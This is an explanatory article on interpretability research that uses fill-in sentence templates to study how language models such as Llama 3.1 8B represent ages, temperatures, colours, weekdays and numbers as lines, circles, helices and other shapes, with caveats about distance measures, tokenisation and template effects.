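# Prompt templates as a way to measure how language models represent numbers and categories

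## How a fill-in sentence is used to read a model's representation of a concept

A prompt template is a fixed sentence with a blank in it, such as "They are {age} years old." Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks compute internally, fill the blank with one value after another, run the model on each version, and record some of the numbers it computes. Each version yields a list of numbers, which they treat as a point in space. The points for many ages may form a line, an arc or a few clumps, and researchers take that arrangement as evidence of how the model represents age.

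### One sentence, followed through the model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses the age sentence, along with templates for concepts such as temperature and colour, on Llama 3.1 8B. This is a fairly small model from Meta whose internal computations anyone can inspect. One version of the age sentence has 42 in the blank.

The model processes text in pieces called tokens, which here are "They", "are", "42", "years", "old" and the full stop. Many models also use a separate token for the space before a number. How a number splits depends on the model. Llama 3 has a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), while Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit, so their prompt becomes one token longer when the age goes from 9 to 10. In Llama, every age up to 99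 is therefore one token. Many models group digits in threes, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) inferred this grouping for two Claude models from their token counts.

The model replaces each token with a vector, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each layer adds its output to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. In each layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and the remaining components work on each token separately.

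In the age sentence, the full stop is the same token in every version of the prompt, so its vector starts out the same whatever the age is. Any information about the age that later appears in that vector must have come from the number through attention.

The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation. A prompt of six or seven tokens produces around two hundred activations across the model's 32 layers. Bhalla and colleagues kept only the one at the last token in layer 19. They did this for 99 ages, which gave them a table with 99 rows and 4,096 columns. They based every plot, distance and claim about the shape of "age" on that table.

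### Why the number comes in a sentence

The number 70 on its own could be an age, a speed limit, a price or a page number. A fill-in sentence makes clear which is meant. It also keeps the rest of the text the same, so any difference between two activations should come from the value.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, puts the idea into a definition. Write a for the activation, v for the value of the concept under study and c for the values of all other concepts. The geometry of the concept is then the path traced by

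φ(v; c) = E[a | this concept = v, all others = c],

the average activation as v moves and c stays put. With a robot in a simulator, one sweeps a distance or a wrist angle. With text, a template is the cheap way to do the same thing.

A fill-in sentence isolates the concept only approximately. Bhalla and colleagues write that their strings vary "primarily" along the concept. The qualifier is fair, because a sentence about a 3-year-old belongs in different texts from a sentence about a 93-year-old, and in some models the number of tokens changes too. The formula also depends on the context, c, so it defines the geometry of age in a particular context and does not guarantee that another context would give the same path.

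Some values don't need a fill-in sentence because the concept is clear from the value alone. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave the bare strings "1st January", "2nd January" and so on through the year to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The vectors lay roughly around a loop.

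### Comparing the vectors

Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions, so researchers summarise the table. A made-up case with three numbers per vector is enough to see how the usual summaries work, and where they disagree:

- age 20: (0, 0, 4)
- age 40: (2, 1, 4)
- age 60: (4, 1, 4)
- age 80: (6, 0, 4)

Several prompts often share a value, and the average of their vectors is the centroid for that value. If two prompts about 40-year-olds had given (1, 1, 4) and (3, 1, 4), the centroid would be the (2, 1, 4) in the list. Averaging cancels the differences between the prompts and keeps what they have in common, including any shared wording.

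Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the mean of all the points, here (3, 0.5, 4). The third number is the same for every age, so it becomes zero and only the first two still vary. PCA then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Here the first number accounts for 95% of the variance and the second for 5%, and a plot of the two shows a shallow arch.

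A two-dimensional plot can lose information about real activations, though it loses none in this example. Earlier work had shown weekday and month representations from the model Mistral 7B as rings in two dimensions. Modell and colleagues re-plotted them and found that the points also move up and down along a third dimension.

The other approach is to measure distances between pairs of points. Ordinary straight-line distance is called Euclidean. Cosine distance ignores how long the vectors are and looks only at the angle between them, as seen from the origin:

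cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a. It is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.

| Pair of ages | Gap in years | Ratio | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 0.13 |
| 20 and 60 | 40 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 0.30 |
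| 20 and 80 | 60 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.45 |
| 40 and 60 | 20 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 40 and 80 | 40 | 2.00 | 4.12 | 0.15 |
| 60 and 80 | 20 | 1.33 | 2.24 | 0.03 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses such a table to test a hypothesis. The method comes from neuroscience. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps: record a pattern of activity for each stimulus, compute the distance between every pair of patterns, and correlate those distances with the distances that the hypothesis predicts. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances, which tests only whether the hypothesis predicts their order, and they shuffle the labels many times to see how high a correlation would arise by chance.

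One hypothesis is that the model spaces ages evenly, so that the gap in years predicts the distance. Another is that ratios matter, so that 20 and 40 lie as far apart as 40 and 80. When both are tested on the same four vectors, even spacing fits better under Euclidean distance, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.84 for ratios. Ratios fit better under cosine distance, with 0.99 against 0.93 for even spacing.

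The third number causes this. It is the same for all four ages, so it can be thought of as the sentence's contribution, and it doesn't affect Euclidean distance or PCA. But cosine distance measures angles from the origin, and the third number determines how far away the origin is. If a different sentence had made it 40 instead of 4, the largest cosine distance in the table would fall from 0.45 to 0.01. Subtracting the mean first removes the problem, but then every angle depends on which ages the researcher happened to include. There is no standard choice of distance measure. For example, *THINGSvision*, a Python toolbox that runs RSA on neural networks, offers Euclidean, correlation and cosine distance among its options.

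### A direction or a curve

Much interpretability research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept is a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that step can serve as a direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers that used the term up to the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

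The word "linear" has caused some confusion. *The world inside neural networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses it only for representations in which a concept is a direction and its intensity is the magnitude along that direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that the model's state at any moment is a sum of a few of many such representations. Under this hypothesis, age would be one line, with 80 further along it than 40.

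Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that models represent concepts along straight lines. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. One might expect this, since a straight line would separate the first and last days, which are neighbours in the weekly cycle. They count such a shape as a single feature only if it can't be split into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together. The circles are still linear in the sense that they fit inside a small flat subspace, but they are not one-dimensional.

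The rival account generalises from the circle to the concept manifold, a low-dimensional, often curved shape along which the activations for a concept's values lie. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values together with a distance between them, such as the difference between two years or the shorter way round the calendar between two dates. They assume that values and representations correspond one to one and continuously, so a range of values becomes a curve and a cycle becomes a loop. They prove that if cosine similarity also falls off with distance between neighbouring values, lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve matched their true order with a rank correlation above 0.99.

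Modell and colleagues explain why a model would represent a value along a curve instead of a straight line by pointing to what the next layer can compute easily, which is weighted sums. A weighted sum over a straight line returns only the value itself, rescaled or shifted. If the line bends into further dimensions, weighted sums can also return other functions of the value. In the made-up vectors, the second number is 1 for ages in the middle and 0 for the youngest and oldest, a distinction that no weighted sum could extract from the first number alone.

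The linear hypothesis is a special case of the manifold account, because Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, and a straight ray is the simplest manifold they allow. They write that their use of the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The two accounts are also hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers often fit a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to predict the value from the activation, but a good probe does not rule out a curve. In the made-up example, the points lie on an arch, yet a probe would predict age perfectly because age equals 20 plus ten times the first number. Conversely, a visible curve may be only a 5% deviation that the model never uses.

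### What else the shape depends on

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is neither true nor false until one specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Their best example is a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the black-or-white description might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

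The data in a templated experiment consist of one sentence and a list of values to fill it in, so claims that a model represents concepts as lines or curves are shorthand for much narrower findings. For example, "the model represents age as a line" may describe only Llama 3.1 8B, in layer 19, at the full stop, over 99 versions of a single sentence. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, reports all its results separately by model, task, layer, concept and experimental setting, for a total of 4,860 cells.

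Results in *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) suggest that the choice of sentence largely determines where a model's representations of numbers lie, while their arrangement relative to one another depends largely on the concept. The study put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, arithmetic and order. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation under one kind of sentence typically captured less than a fifth of the variance under another. The relative arrangement of the numbers was mostly preserved between kinds of sentence, though less well for sentences about odd and even numbers or about primes.

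"Largely" allows for two kinds of template influence. A template effect shifts all values equally, as the third number in the example does, and PCA removes it automatically. A template-value interaction changes how the values are arranged. For example, a sentence about pensions might move 60 and 80 closer together and leave 20 and 40 in place. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) makes it plausible that contexts do more than shift everything equally. It tracked how concept words move away from their position in a neutral context and found that no single direction dominated the movement. A researcher with only one template cannot detect an interaction, because there is no second arrangement to compare.

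A shape can therefore belong to the concept, to the prompt, or to both, and which it is depends on a series of choices:

1. the concept, and the sentence that introduces it;
2. what goes into the blank, including the spelling, the unit and the range of values;
3. the token and the layer at which to record the activation;
4. the surrounding words, which may merely state the value or may pose a question that depends on it;
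5. for categories such as colours, how to handle a value that comes with its own wording;
6. whether to stop at the shape or to alter the activation and see if the output changes as predicted;
7. which other sentences and values to compare, so as to separate the template's share of the shape from the concept's.

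## Templates for colour, temperature, age and date, and the shapes reported

Bhalla and colleagues wrote six fill-in sentences for Llama 3.1 8B, including "They are {age} years old". They were mainly studying sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Interpretability researchers often use that list as a catalogue of a model's concepts. Bhalla and colleagues used the sentences to produce curves on which they could test what happens to the catalogue when a concept lies along a curve.

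| Concept | Sentence | Prompts | Shape reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | The hex code {h_code} is for the color | about 900 | paraboloid |
| Temperature | Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside | 150 | line |
| Age | They are {age} years old. | 99 | line |
| Year | The date is {year} | 199 | helix |
| Day of the week | It's {time} on {day} | 420 | circle |
| Place | The geographical coordinates {lat, lon} are in the country of | about 4,000 | tree |

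They used the last token in layer 19 for all six sentences. In the sentences about colour, temperature, age and place, this token is a word or full stop that follows the value and never changes. The sentences about years and days end with the value itself.

### What the shapes mean

A line here is a series of points connected in order, with two ends. If temperature forms a line, 40 degrees lies between 30 and 50, and the highest and lowest temperatures are at opposite ends. The line may be curved, since Bhalla and colleagues describe their plots in general as curved.

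Points on a circle of radius r have the form (r cos θ, r sin θ), where θ is the angle. A helix adds a third coordinate that rises steadily with the angle, giving (r cos θ, r sin θ, αθ). Each year on a helix has as neighbours the years just before and after it, and also the years one full turn above and below it. Suppose that the radius is 1, a turn takes ten years and the helix rises by 0.1 a year. Then 1985 is 1 away from 1995 but 2.06 away from 1990, which is on the opposite side of the helix. These numbers are invented, though a ten-year turn would fit the autoencoder features that Bhalla and colleagues found to respond to the last digit of a year. Bhalla and colleagues write that nearby points have similar meanings in all of their plots. On a helix like this one, that is true only if sharing a last digit counts as a similarity in meaning.

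A paraboloid is a bowl-shaped surface, so two numbers locate a point on it. For colour these are hue, which changes around the bowl, and lightness, which changes between the bottom and the rim. In the tree for places, the points form groups within groups, as countries do within continents. It would have been equally reasonable to expect a map, with points arranged by latitude and longitude. The template sentence stops just before the name of a country, which may have favoured the grouping.

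Temperatures, ages and years are all whole numbers, yet two of them form lines and one forms a helix. Results for plain numbers also vary, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* cites separate studies that place them on a helix, on circles for the individual digits, and on a line. The six sentences differ in wording, range of values and position of the value as well as in concept, and any of these other differences could have produced a helix instead of a line. Bhalla and colleagues also named the shapes from the plots, without testing, for example, whether a helix fit better than a simple arc.

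### How well the sentences isolate a concept

Bhalla and colleagues assume only that their strings "vary primarily along this concept's value". In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Alexander Modell makes the stricter assumption that the concept's value is statistically independent of everything else the text means. A colour named after a fruit would break that assumption, because the word also refers to the fruit.

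Even the looser assumption looks doubtful for days of the week, because that sentence has a second blank for the time. If the 420 prompts are evenly spread, each day has 60, which differ only in the time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran a nearly identical sentence, "It was {time} on {day}.", through the same model with 22 clock hours. At the day token, the first principal component corresponded to the hour, and the days formed a ring in the second and third. A plot of the first two components would therefore have shown the ring edge-on.

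Bhalla and colleagues used one sentence per concept and did not compare wordings in the main text or the appendices. They compared autoencoders and found that different ones produced very similar geometry for a given concept, even when their individual directions differed. But for each concept, all the autoencoders received activations from the same sentence, so this result can't show that a different sentence would give the same shape. The only other wordings in the appendices are endings such as ", which is", which they added to the sentences for a steering test. For those, they report how the model's next word changed but give no shapes.

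### The weekday circle

The weekday circle was found before this set of templates existed, and without using a template. In 2024, Engels and colleagues sorted the directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups by similarity, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. This gave circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third components. The first component was a kind of intensity that made the circle wider or narrower, so Engels and colleagues suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone.

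They then wrote templates for tasks in which a model might use the circles. One was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with seven starting days and seven durations, which gave 49 prompts. A similar sentence about months gave 144. Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the month problems and 29 of the weekday problems, and Mistral 7B solved 125 and 31. GPT-2 solved only 10 and 8, although it has the circles too. In Llama and Mistral, the activations at the starting day or month formed a circle in the first two components at many layers. The earlier circles were in the second and third components, which suggests that a circle's rank depends on what else varies in the prompts.

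Engels and colleagues recognised that a shape might appear only with a particular kind of prompt. They raised this about earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U-shape but showed this for only one specific set of prompts.

A circle of days could represent a continuous cycle of time or only seven points in the right order. Engels and colleagues tested for a continuous cycle with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrases moved each day's position on the circle towards the day before, and the late phrases moved it towards the day after. The researchers concluded that the model can place intermediate times on the circle.

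Gupta and colleagues found the same movement in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Clock times shifted a day's position on the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved inwards, towards the centre of the ring, rather than round it from one day to the other.

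On this evidence, the days form seven clusters, and the researcher draws the curve between them. This is consistent with the manifold account, because under Modell and colleagues' definition a concept with seven separate values should produce seven separate points. But it does mean that "circle" in the table mainly describes the order of the days, not the space between them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, have similar gaps.

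### Distance along a curve

The theorem by Modell and colleagues gives conditions under which distances along a curve are meaningful, and not only the order of the values. Write φ(z) for the vector that represents the value z, scaled to length one, and d(z, z′) for the distance between two values. In these terms, the two hypotheses are:

1. φ is one-to-one and continuous.
2. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity φ(z) · φ(z′) equals g(d(z, z′)²), where g is a smooth function with g′(0) < 0, so it falls as the distance grows.

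If both hold, then for any path through the values,

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For neighbouring values, the cosine similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between their vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Every small step along the curve is the same multiple of the matching step in the concept, and adding up the steps shows that the length of a whole path is also that multiple of the distance covered in the concept. As a check, if hues lay on a perfect circle of radius one, two hues separated by an angle d would have a cosine similarity of cos d, which is about 1 − d²/2 for small d. That makes g′(0) = −½ and the multiple exactly 1, which is correct because arc length on a circle of radius one equals the angle.

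The theorem implies that if a template adds the same vector to every value's representation, at right angles to the curve, all the cosine similarities move closer to 1 and the multiple shrinks but is still the same everywhere along the curve. This effect preserves the proportions along the curve, but an interaction between template and value may change them.

Modell and colleagues tested the idea on years, dates and colours. They estimated distance along each curve by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route. For years, they used GPT-2 small activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted with an autoencoder, rather than a template. About 98.5% of pairs of years were in the right order along the curve (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97).

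A high rank correlation does not show whether the curve is straight, arched or coiled, or how the years are spaced along it. Years would also be in perfect order along a helix, so the result is compatible with the helix that Bhalla and colleagues report for Llama. When Modell and colleagues compared distance along the curve with the difference in years, the two were not proportional, because recent years were farther apart on the curve. They then tried a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), which counts back from the year in which OpenAI released GPT-2. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. With this scale, the correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. They chose it after the simpler scale had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

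The OpenAI embedding model represented bare dates such as "1st January" as a loop. Distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way round the year. Cosine similarity was a poor measure of the separation between dates that are far apart. The theorem allows this because its second hypothesis covers only close neighbours. For colours, the paper describes the match between the loop and an evenly spaced colour wheel as only weakly plausible.

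For dates and colours, the distances tended to match only after PCA had reduced the embeddings to a few components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. Modell and colleagues suspect that similarity in the model is much richer than a single distance in days or degrees of hue.

### Two shapes for colour

Templates for colour go back at least to 2021, when Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues published *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They placed 122 English colour terms in three frames: "the {object} is {colour}", "i have a {colour} {object}" and "the {colour} {object} is there". With 18 objects, this gave 54 sentences per term and 6,588 in total, and they averaged each term's activations over its 54 sentences. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the activations for the 18 most common terms with CIELAB, a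 colour space in which distance approximates the difference that people perceive.

Abdou and colleagues also tested the colour word alone and in random sentences from the web. In the best layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, the rank correlation with CIELAB was 0.16 for the word alone, 0.24 for the controlled sentence frames and 0.26 for the random sentences. For ELECTRA, a similar model, the correlations were 0.13, 0.23 and 0.25. The correlation for the word alone was erratic, averaging about zero across layers but reaching 0.33 in one layer of a third model, RoBERTa. Putting the word in a sentence made the result steadier, but the frames did no better than random sentences on this measure. The frames did slightly better when Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map from activations to colours. Because they averaged over the frames, their results can't show whether each frame would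 have given the same arrangement.

Modell and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues each used a single sentence for colour, rather than averaging over several, and found different shapes. Modell and colleagues filled the blank with colour names from a survey by the web comic XKCD. The names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. Bhalla and colleagues filled it with hex codes, which formed a bowl. Web designers use hex codes to specify colours, with two characters each for the amounts of red, green and blue, so pure red is FF0000.

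| | Hex codes | Colour names |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The hex code {h_code} is for the color | The color of the object is {color}. What color is the object? |
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, which generates text | an OpenAI embedding model |
| Vector | last token, layer 19; 4,096 numbers | one for the whole text; 3,072 numbers, scaled to length one |
| Colours removed first | none reported | low saturation (below 0.4), high brightness (above 0.8), names that do not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers |
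| Shape | bowl, with hue around it and lightness from bottom to rim | loop of hues |

Every row differs, and most of the differences could plausibly affect the shape. For example, Modell and colleagues filtered out greyish and very bright colours, which reduces the variation in everything except hue. Cutting away part of a bowl may leave a band, which looks like a loop from above, so the same model might have produced a bowl from the full set of names.

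The inputs also carry different information. A hex code gives exact amounts of red, green and blue but doesn't name the hue, so the model has to infer it. A colour name gives the hue directly but is often vague about lightness. The hex sentence stops where a colour name should follow, so its last activation may partly reflect the name the model is about to produce. An embedding model is instead trained to give similar texts similar vectors.

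In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) ran colour descriptions such as "bright red" and "dull teal", without a surrounding sentence, through six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the model that gave the bowl shape. They averaged each model's representations over the tokens of each description and scored how well the similarities between descriptions matched those in the CIELAB colour space, with 1 as a perfect match. In samples of 122 English descriptions, Llama's score was highest before the first layer, at 0.24, and had dropped to 0.14 by the last.

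These weak matches don't rule out the bowl. The score uses every dimension of the activations, while a PCA plot shows only the leading principal components. A tidy shape can appear there even if most of the activation has little to do with perceived colour. Layer 19 is also well past the layer where the match was best.

Loyola and colleagues also provide evidence that the choice of names matters. In Llama, descriptions that contain a basic colour word, such as "red" or "green", had a peak score of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for the rest. Modell and colleagues had dropped names that don't obviously refer to a colour, including those of fruits and gemstones, which probably made their loop cleaner than an unfiltered list would have.

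A loop of hues also appears in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the loop as continuous but warped, with the hues that English speakers call green bunched together. The order of the hues recurs across names, hex codes and vision-language models, and is the best-supported part of the colour results. The spacing of the hues and the place of lightness are much less certain. Neither the bowl nor the loop can count as the model's colour space until someone varies the input, sentence, model and filter separately.

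## What fills the blank: spelling, units and range of values

A value goes into the blank as text, so a model has to learn from its training data that "99" stands for a quantity just below "100". It also learns which numbers look alike. Two values can be close in quantity but spelled very differently, or the reverse, so the distance between their activations may reflect either quantity or spelling.

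The usual measure of difference in spelling is edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another.

| Pair | Difference in quantity | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 1 |
| #7F0000 and #800000 | 1 step of red | 2 |
| #0F0000 and #FF0000 | 240 steps of red | 1 |

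Hex codes use base 16, with A to F as the digits for 10 to 15. The 7F in the third row is therefore 7 × 16 + 15 = 127, and 80 is 8 × 16 = 128.

Edit distance counts characters, but the model receives tokens. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Nothing in the input therefore shows that 100 and 900 share two digits, and Llama can only have learned this in training. Its tokeniser splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1985 becomes 198 and 5. It also splits wherever a letter meets a digit. The colour code 7F0000 becomes 7, F, 000 and 0, while 800000 becomes 800 and 000, so increasing red by one step halves the number of tokens.

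The number of tokens in a name can dominate a plot of a model's representations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) put the names of 48 US states into "The location of the US state {state}" and ran the sentence through Google's Gemma 2 2B. The first principal component was strongest for states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia. They left it out before comparing the other components with a map. A plot of the first two components would have had token count on one axis and geography on the other.

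### Numbers compared as strings

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) measured the competition between spelling and quantity by asking models how similar two numbers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts covered every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, for a total of a million questions for each of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B.

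They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was edit distance. The other, which they call log-linear distance, is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. It simplifies to one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance between 99 and 100 is 0.01, and between 100 and 900 it is 0.89.

Marjieh and colleagues also repeated the task with each number inside int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark a value as an integer or as a string of characters. The table shows how much of the variance in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the six models.

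| How the prompt wrote each number | Log-linear alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| inside int( ) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| inside str( ) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The separate figures add up to more than the joint one because the two distances overlap, since numbers that share their leading digits are often close in value too. A fairer measure of the influence of spelling is how much edit distance adds to a prediction that already includes log-linear distance. This is about 0.12 for plain numbers, 0.08 for int( ) and 0.21 for str( ). So the label changes the balance between spelling and value, but spelling still has some influence even when the prompt marks the values as integers.

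Spelling matters more in unfamiliar notation. When Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 4, the share that edit distance explained in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.11 to 0.37, and the log-linear share fell from 0.78 to 0.34. GPT-4o shifted the same way, but less. These results are a reason to expect more influence from spelling in a colour experiment with hex codes than in one with ages, although hex codes are more common in ordinary text than base 4. The bowl that Bhalla and colleagues found doesn't show whether spelling has this influence. They used about 900 of the 16.8 million possible codes, so pairs like 7F0000 and 800000, where spelling and colour disagree most, would rarely have come up.

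To look for the same mixture inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the activation in layer 25 at the colon that ends the prompt, just before the rating. On pairs of numbers up to 500, the predictions of a probe trained on log-linear distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with edit distance. For a probe trained on edit distance, the correlations were 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log-linear distance. Some of this cross-correlation arises because the two distances overlap. The probes show that both kinds of information are available when the model is about to compare two numbers. They don't show how the model would represent a single number in a template such as "They are {age} years old."

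The mixture can lead to wrong answers. In one task, the model had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. Llama 3.1 8B picked the tube whose number was spelled more like the target, here 685, in 37% of such problems with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.4%. Both models date from 2024. The Llama result is relevant here because the same model produced the line for age and the bowl for colour.

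### Measurements and units

Embedding models have similar trouble with physical quantities. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 of them on phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters", and checked whether cosine similarity ranked the phrases by physical distance. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the best model scored 50 and the average was 36. Newer and larger models did not do consistently better. In the two models Opitz and Michail examined most closely, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

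They suspected that spelling influenced the similarities, so they tested whether edit distance or numerical distance better predicted the similarities between 100 random numbers, half of them whole and half with five decimal places. Edit distance was the better predictor in 19 of the 24 models. For pairs of whole numbers alone, edit distance in characters was the better predictor in all 24. The two measures conflict especially sharply here because the numbers ranged from −1,000 to 1,000. For example, −500 and 500 are one edit apart but differ by 1,000.

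Cosine similarity weighs every coordinate of a vector equally, so it may have hidden a quantity that was present. To test this, Opitz and Michail trained a regression to weight the absolute difference between two vectors in each coordinate. The average score rose by only 3 points, so it is unlikely that a few coordinates hold the quantity. A direction that mixes many coordinates could still hold it, because taking absolute values one coordinate at a time destroys that information. The result is therefore compatible with the orderly loop of dates that Modell and colleagues found in an embedding model after PCA.

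The same quantity can also be written in different units. "1 meter" and "100 centimeters" should have a similarity close to 1, and so should any other pair of equal lengths. Opitz and Michail found no pair of units for which this held across all sizes. The highest similarity was about 0.9, for seconds and milliseconds in one of the Qwen models. The same problem occurred with numerals and number words. In that Qwen model, "nine liters" was dissimilar to every quantity of liters written in digits, including 9.

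In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) reports a comparable result for text-generating models. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the representations of two different durations in the same unit were more alike than those of one duration in two units, so "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" had different representations. The same was true of lengths. This suggests that a sweep through Fahrenheit values shows only the geometry of Fahrenheit phrases. Matched prompts can test whether Celsius phrases for the same temperatures have similar representations.

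The choice of unit also affects what counts as even spacing. Going from 50 to 100 degrees Fahrenheit doubles the number, but the same change in Celsius, from 10 to about 38, nearly quadruples it. If a model spaced temperatures by the ratio of the numbers, the arrangement would depend on the scale and have little to do with warmth.

### Digit circles and the helix of years

Edit distance treats the digits 1 and 2 as no more alike than 1 and 6. Levy and Geva found that language models represent numbers in a more structured way. They first noticed that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. They also had the model choose the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the difference was in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If the model were comparing quantities,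 it should have been most accurate on the hundreds.

They then looked for the individual digits in the activations. For a digit t, they defined a target point on a circle,

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)),

which arranges the ten digits like the hours on a clock, with 9 next to 0. The input was a bare number from 1 to 2,000, with no sentence around it. Levy and Geva trained a linear map from the activation at the last token to the circle for each digit, using 1,800 of the numbers, and tested it on the other 200. It recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. Most other number bases gave less than 20%. A single circle for the whole value gave less than 1%.

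Distances on these circles match neither edit distance nor difference in quantity. Suppose that the hundreds, tens and units digits each have a circle of radius 1, and write 99 as 099. Going from 099 to 100 moves all three digits by one step, a distance of √3 × 2 sin 18° ≈ 1.07. Going from 100 to 900 moves one digit by two steps, back through 0, a distance of 2 sin 36° ≈ 1.18. Going from 100 to 600 or from 100 to 105 moves one digit to the opposite side of its circle, a distance of 2. Real circles may differ in size, but with any digit code of this kind, the similarity between numbers will rise and fall at regular intervals.

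Levy and Geva also edited Llama's internal representations of digits. In a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the tens digit half a turn round its circle in layer 3, which should change the answer to 325. Depending on the digit they altered, the model gave exactly the intended answer 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. When they instead shifted the number's value along a single line, they succeeded in under 1% of cases. They conclude that Llama uses the circles, but say it may store a number in several ways at once.

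A model can represent both a number's digits and its size. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) described the representation of numbers in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, as a helix that combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line tracks the number's size, and the circle with period 10 tracks its last digit.

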